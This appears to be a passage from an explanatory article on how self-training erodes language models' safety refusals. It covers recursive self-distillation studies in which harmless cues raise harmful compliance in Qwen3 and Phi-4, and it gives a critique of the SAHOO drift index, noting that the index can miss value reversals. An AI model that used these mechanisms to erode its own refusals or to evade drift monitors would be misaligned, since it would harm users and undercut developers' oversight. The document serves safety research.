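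A long run of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests to refuse. A consistent push has a preferred direction, unlike neutral drift.

Small changes in each round of training can add up to a large change in a model's behavior. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and each round multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.1. The KL divergence between one round's model and the next never exceeds about 0.001 nats, but after 50 rounds the model complies with 54% of harmful requests and is 1.8 nats from the original. *RL's Razor* measures distance after training on a single task, so its results don't rule out this gradual drift over many rounds.

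A bias can also pass through text that looks harmless, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to a summary by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a student model can acquire a trait of its teacher, such as a preference for owls, from seemingly unrelated data such as number sequences or code. Removing objectionable passages from the generated text might therefore not stop a bias from spreading in a self-training loop. But subliminal learning requires a teacher that already has the trait, so it can't explain how a loop acquires a new one.

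Filtering seems unreliable in practice. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing SFT examples with an undesirable property often does surprisingly little to remove the property from the trained model. The paper discusses seven hypotheses for this, so hidden signals may not be the reason.

### Safe answers, harmless cues and growing compliance

In October 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the most direct evidence of drift, which they call progressive misalignment. They used recursive self-distillation, in which the teacher is always the latest version of the model with an extra cue in its prompt.

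The researchers trained two models on 20 harmful prompts. Before training, both models refused these prompts or gave another safe answer. Each run used a single cue for all prompts: "Excellent", "I like Owls" or, as a control, "Do not help with my request". After training, the researchers tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe questions, where a judge model classifies each answer as refusal or compliance.

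When the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the responses (the off-policy version), compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. The irrelevant remark about owls raised it to as much as 89% in Phi-4. With the control cue, compliance fell or stayed about the same, so repeated self-distillation doesn't always weaken refusals.

These figures come from the worst checkpoint of each run. The researchers excluded models that gave more than 5% degenerate answers, then picked the checkpoint with the highest combined score for unsafe behaviour on a validation set. The same rule makes the control more convincing, because even its worst checkpoint was about as safe as the original model.

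| Training prompts | Extra context | Model | Compliance before | After, off-policy | After, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful | "Excellent" | Qwen3 14B | 31% | 97% | 47–57% |
| 20 harmful | "Excellent" | Phi-4 14B | 26% | 94% | 47–57% |
| 20 harmful | Simulated user | Qwen3 14B | 31% | up to 64% | up to 55% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | "Excellent" | Qwen3 14B | 31% | 72% | 14% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | "Excellent" | Phi-4 14B | 26% | 90% | 75% |
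| Selected harmless | "Excellent" | Qwen3 14B | 31% | 83% | 53% |
| Selected harmless | "Excellent" | Phi-4 14B | 26% | 70% | 70% |

In the on-policy version, the model writes its responses without the cue. Compliance usually rose less in this version, as *RL's Razor* would suggest, but it often still rose a lot.

The simulated user was a smaller Qwen model instructed to be friendly and accept refusals. In the on-policy version, the user reacted to each answer and at first praised the refusals. But it also had to respond positively to anything else the model wrote, so once an unsafe answer appeared, the user praised that too, and its feedback may no longer have been harmless. In the off-policy version, the user spoke before seeing an answer and only expressed a general preference, such as for clear explanations. Compliance still rose in this version, even though the user could not praise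 unsafe answers.

Random harmless prompts caused no misalignment in the team's preliminary tests, so the researchers used a gradient-based method to predict which harmless prompts would weaken refusals. Training on the prompts with the lowest predicted risk slightly lowered Qwen3's compliance but raised Phi-4's from 26% to 55% off-policy and 47% on-policy. Random prompts could presumably raise Phi-4's compliance too, despite the preliminary result.

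Mixing harmless prompts with harmful ones didn't reliably help either. In the on-policy version, Phi-4 ended up more compliant after training on five harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones than after training on 20 harmful ones. The two runs used different learning rates, which may explain the reversal, so no single percentage in the table should be read as a constant of the method.

SORRY-Bench counts any compliance, however useless the answer. StrongREJECT, the study's other test, grades how harmful an answer is and sometimes showed a smaller change. With selected harmless prompts in the on-policy version, Qwen3's SORRY-Bench compliance rose from 31% to 53%, but its StrongREJECT score didn't rise significantly.

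Larger models drifted further. In the Qwen3 family, off-policy training with "Excellent" slightly lowered compliance in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and raised it by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). The smaller models were more compliant to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, which gives self-distillation a larger effect to reinforce.

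The misaligned models did about as well as the originals on grade-school mathematics and on following instructions, so tests of ordinary ability would not have revealed any of this.

### Why the teacher has to change

Compliance rose only when the teacher changed along with the student, so learning from safe answers didn't cause the damage by itself. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the original teacher's 20 safe answers, compliance fell slightly. Compliance also didn't rise when they ran the off-policy version with a teacher frozen at its original weights.

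With a frozen teacher, the student's target is always the original model with "Excellent" in its prompt, which was no more likely to comply than the same model without that word. An updated teacher changes the target after each step, so the student never matches it.

Self-distillation also bypasses the main protection in the argument for fixed values, which is that reinforcement learning can only reward alternatives that the model samples. Self-distillation compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including tokens that weren't sampled. Suppose a model opens its answer with "Sorry" 99.9% of the time and "Sure" 0.1% of the time, and the cue triples the odds of "Sure". The student can learn this increase even from a response that begins with "Sorry". If the student matches the teacher exactly in each round and the cue triples the odds each time, the probability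 of "Sure" reaches 42% after six rounds.

That can't be quite what happened in the experiment, because the cues initially left compliance unchanged or lowered it, and a constant push in that direction would have made the models safer. Either the cues' effect changed as the models changed, or small shifts between different safe openings eventually led to unsafe ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer compounding as a hypothesis, and their data can't yet distinguish between these two versions.

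The trained model's KL divergence from the original was concentrated in the first few tokens of its answers and grew as training went on. This fits earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly affects the opening tokens of a response. A change in those tokens may therefore be enough to stop the model from refusing.

Individual updates can be small. Qwen3 reached 97% compliance after six passes through the 20 prompts, or 120 updates. If the increase were spread evenly, each update would raise the odds of compliance by less than 4%.

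If training continues long enough, the models start producing degenerate text, such as repetitions of the cue. Unsafe but fluent answers appear first, so a developer who watched only for degenerate text would notice the problem too late.

### Did lost diversity cause the drift?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tracked KL divergence and degenerate text, but not entropy or semantic diversity, so their study doesn't show that a loss of diversity destroyed the model's values. A model can move far from its starting point while its answers stay just as varied, for example if it completely reverses its stance.

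The experiment also doesn't fit the claim that safeguards disappear because the model rarely samples them. Both models initially answered all 20 prompts safely, so the safeguards eroded even though training sampled them constantly in the early rounds. The results support the claim that small changes compound, which can happen without any loss of variety.

Qwen3's starting answers were highly uniform, and 18 of the 20 opened with almost the same one-sentence apology. Phi-4's were much more varied, and many steered the user toward a safe topic. Yet the two models ended up almost equally compliant. This comparison gives no sign that uniform refusals caused the compliance, but the models differ in too many other ways for it to settle the question.

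A better test would change entropy and then measure values. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to this in *Safety Instincts*. They found that models had lower entropy when they refused harmful requests than when they complied. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy averaged 0.48 per token for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones. They then used GRPO to train models on their own responses to 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, with low entropy as the only reward. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts that the models resisted.

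| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Low entropy | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| High entropy | 72.1% | 76.3% |
| Random | 85.2% | 84.9% |

In these runs, narrowing strengthened a trained value, as expected from the argument for fixed values. The random reward had almost no effect, so learning from self-generated responses doesn't necessarily cause drift. These runs had a KL penalty, unlike the recursive self-distillation runs.

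The low-entropy reward reinforces whichever behaviour a model already produces with the lowest entropy, which in these models was refusing. A model whose lowest-entropy behaviour was complying would presumably have become more compliant. Late in training, the models sometimes refused harmless questions, and when the KL penalty was too weak they also lost some general ability. High-entropy training made the models worse at mathematics and programming, so general deterioration may explain part of the drop in refusals.

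Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) take a less favourable view of narrow refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. In one chat model they examined, half of the responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of responses. They propose that a model learns such a phrase as an isolated habit, only weakly connected to the request's content, and so loses it easily.

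To test this, they taught three base models to handle harmful requests with either stock refusals or varied responses that explained why each request was harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless instructions. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Stock refusals | Varied, specific responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
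| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 35% → 61% |

Every model ended up safer with varied responses than with stock ones, but mostly because it had started the second stage safer. In Qwen2.5, the harmful share rose by 30 points with varied responses and 26 with stock ones. In Mistral, it rose by 60 and 63 points, respectively. Only Llama clearly retained more of its safety training with varied responses, with an increase of 26 points compared with 38. The varied responses also differed from the stock ones in length and content, so variety may not explain even Llama's result.

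The findings of Shen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues may be compatible, because Shen's team tested the models with hostile prompts, while Zhang's team changed the weights through further training. A narrow refusal could withstand hostile prompts and still disappear under further training. Resistance to further training matters more for a model that keeps learning, but Zhang's second stage used outside data, so it doesn't show whether such refusals would survive when the model trains on its own responses.

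### Limiting drift

Comparing each new model with the original one can reveal a slow change that comparisons between successive rounds would miss. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, build a monitoring system around this idea. Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences between a model's current output and its first output:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{wording}}$$

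The weights come from a small calibration set in which people labelled drift. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, if an answer satisfies none of its stated constraints, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains gets too high, or if quality has barely changed for three cycles.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, for up to 20 cycles each. Quality scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% on questions about common misconceptions. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. All 170 constraint violations occurred on the misconception questions, mostly because the model made things up or was overconfident.

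This is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The experiment had no comparison run without them, so the drift might have been just as small anyway. The cycles also improved answers through new prompts, and the paper describes no training of the model's weights, which is where progressive misalignment occurs. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, so that result is uncertain too.

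The index also measures change of any kind, including changes unrelated to values, such as a model correcting a faulty program. It could also miss a serious change. The meaning term is (1 − cosine similarity)/2 for two embeddings, so even an answer on a completely unrelated subject (a cosine of zero) adds only 0.19 to the index. An answer that switches from "no" to "yes" on the same subject would usually add much less.

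Developers can measure refusals directly by giving the model the same set of harmful requests after every round and comparing its refusal rate with the original model's. Abdel Sadek's frozen-teacher result also suggests keeping the original model as the teacher as a preventive step. But a teacher that never improves limits what the student can learn, and recursive training is attractive because the teacher gets better.
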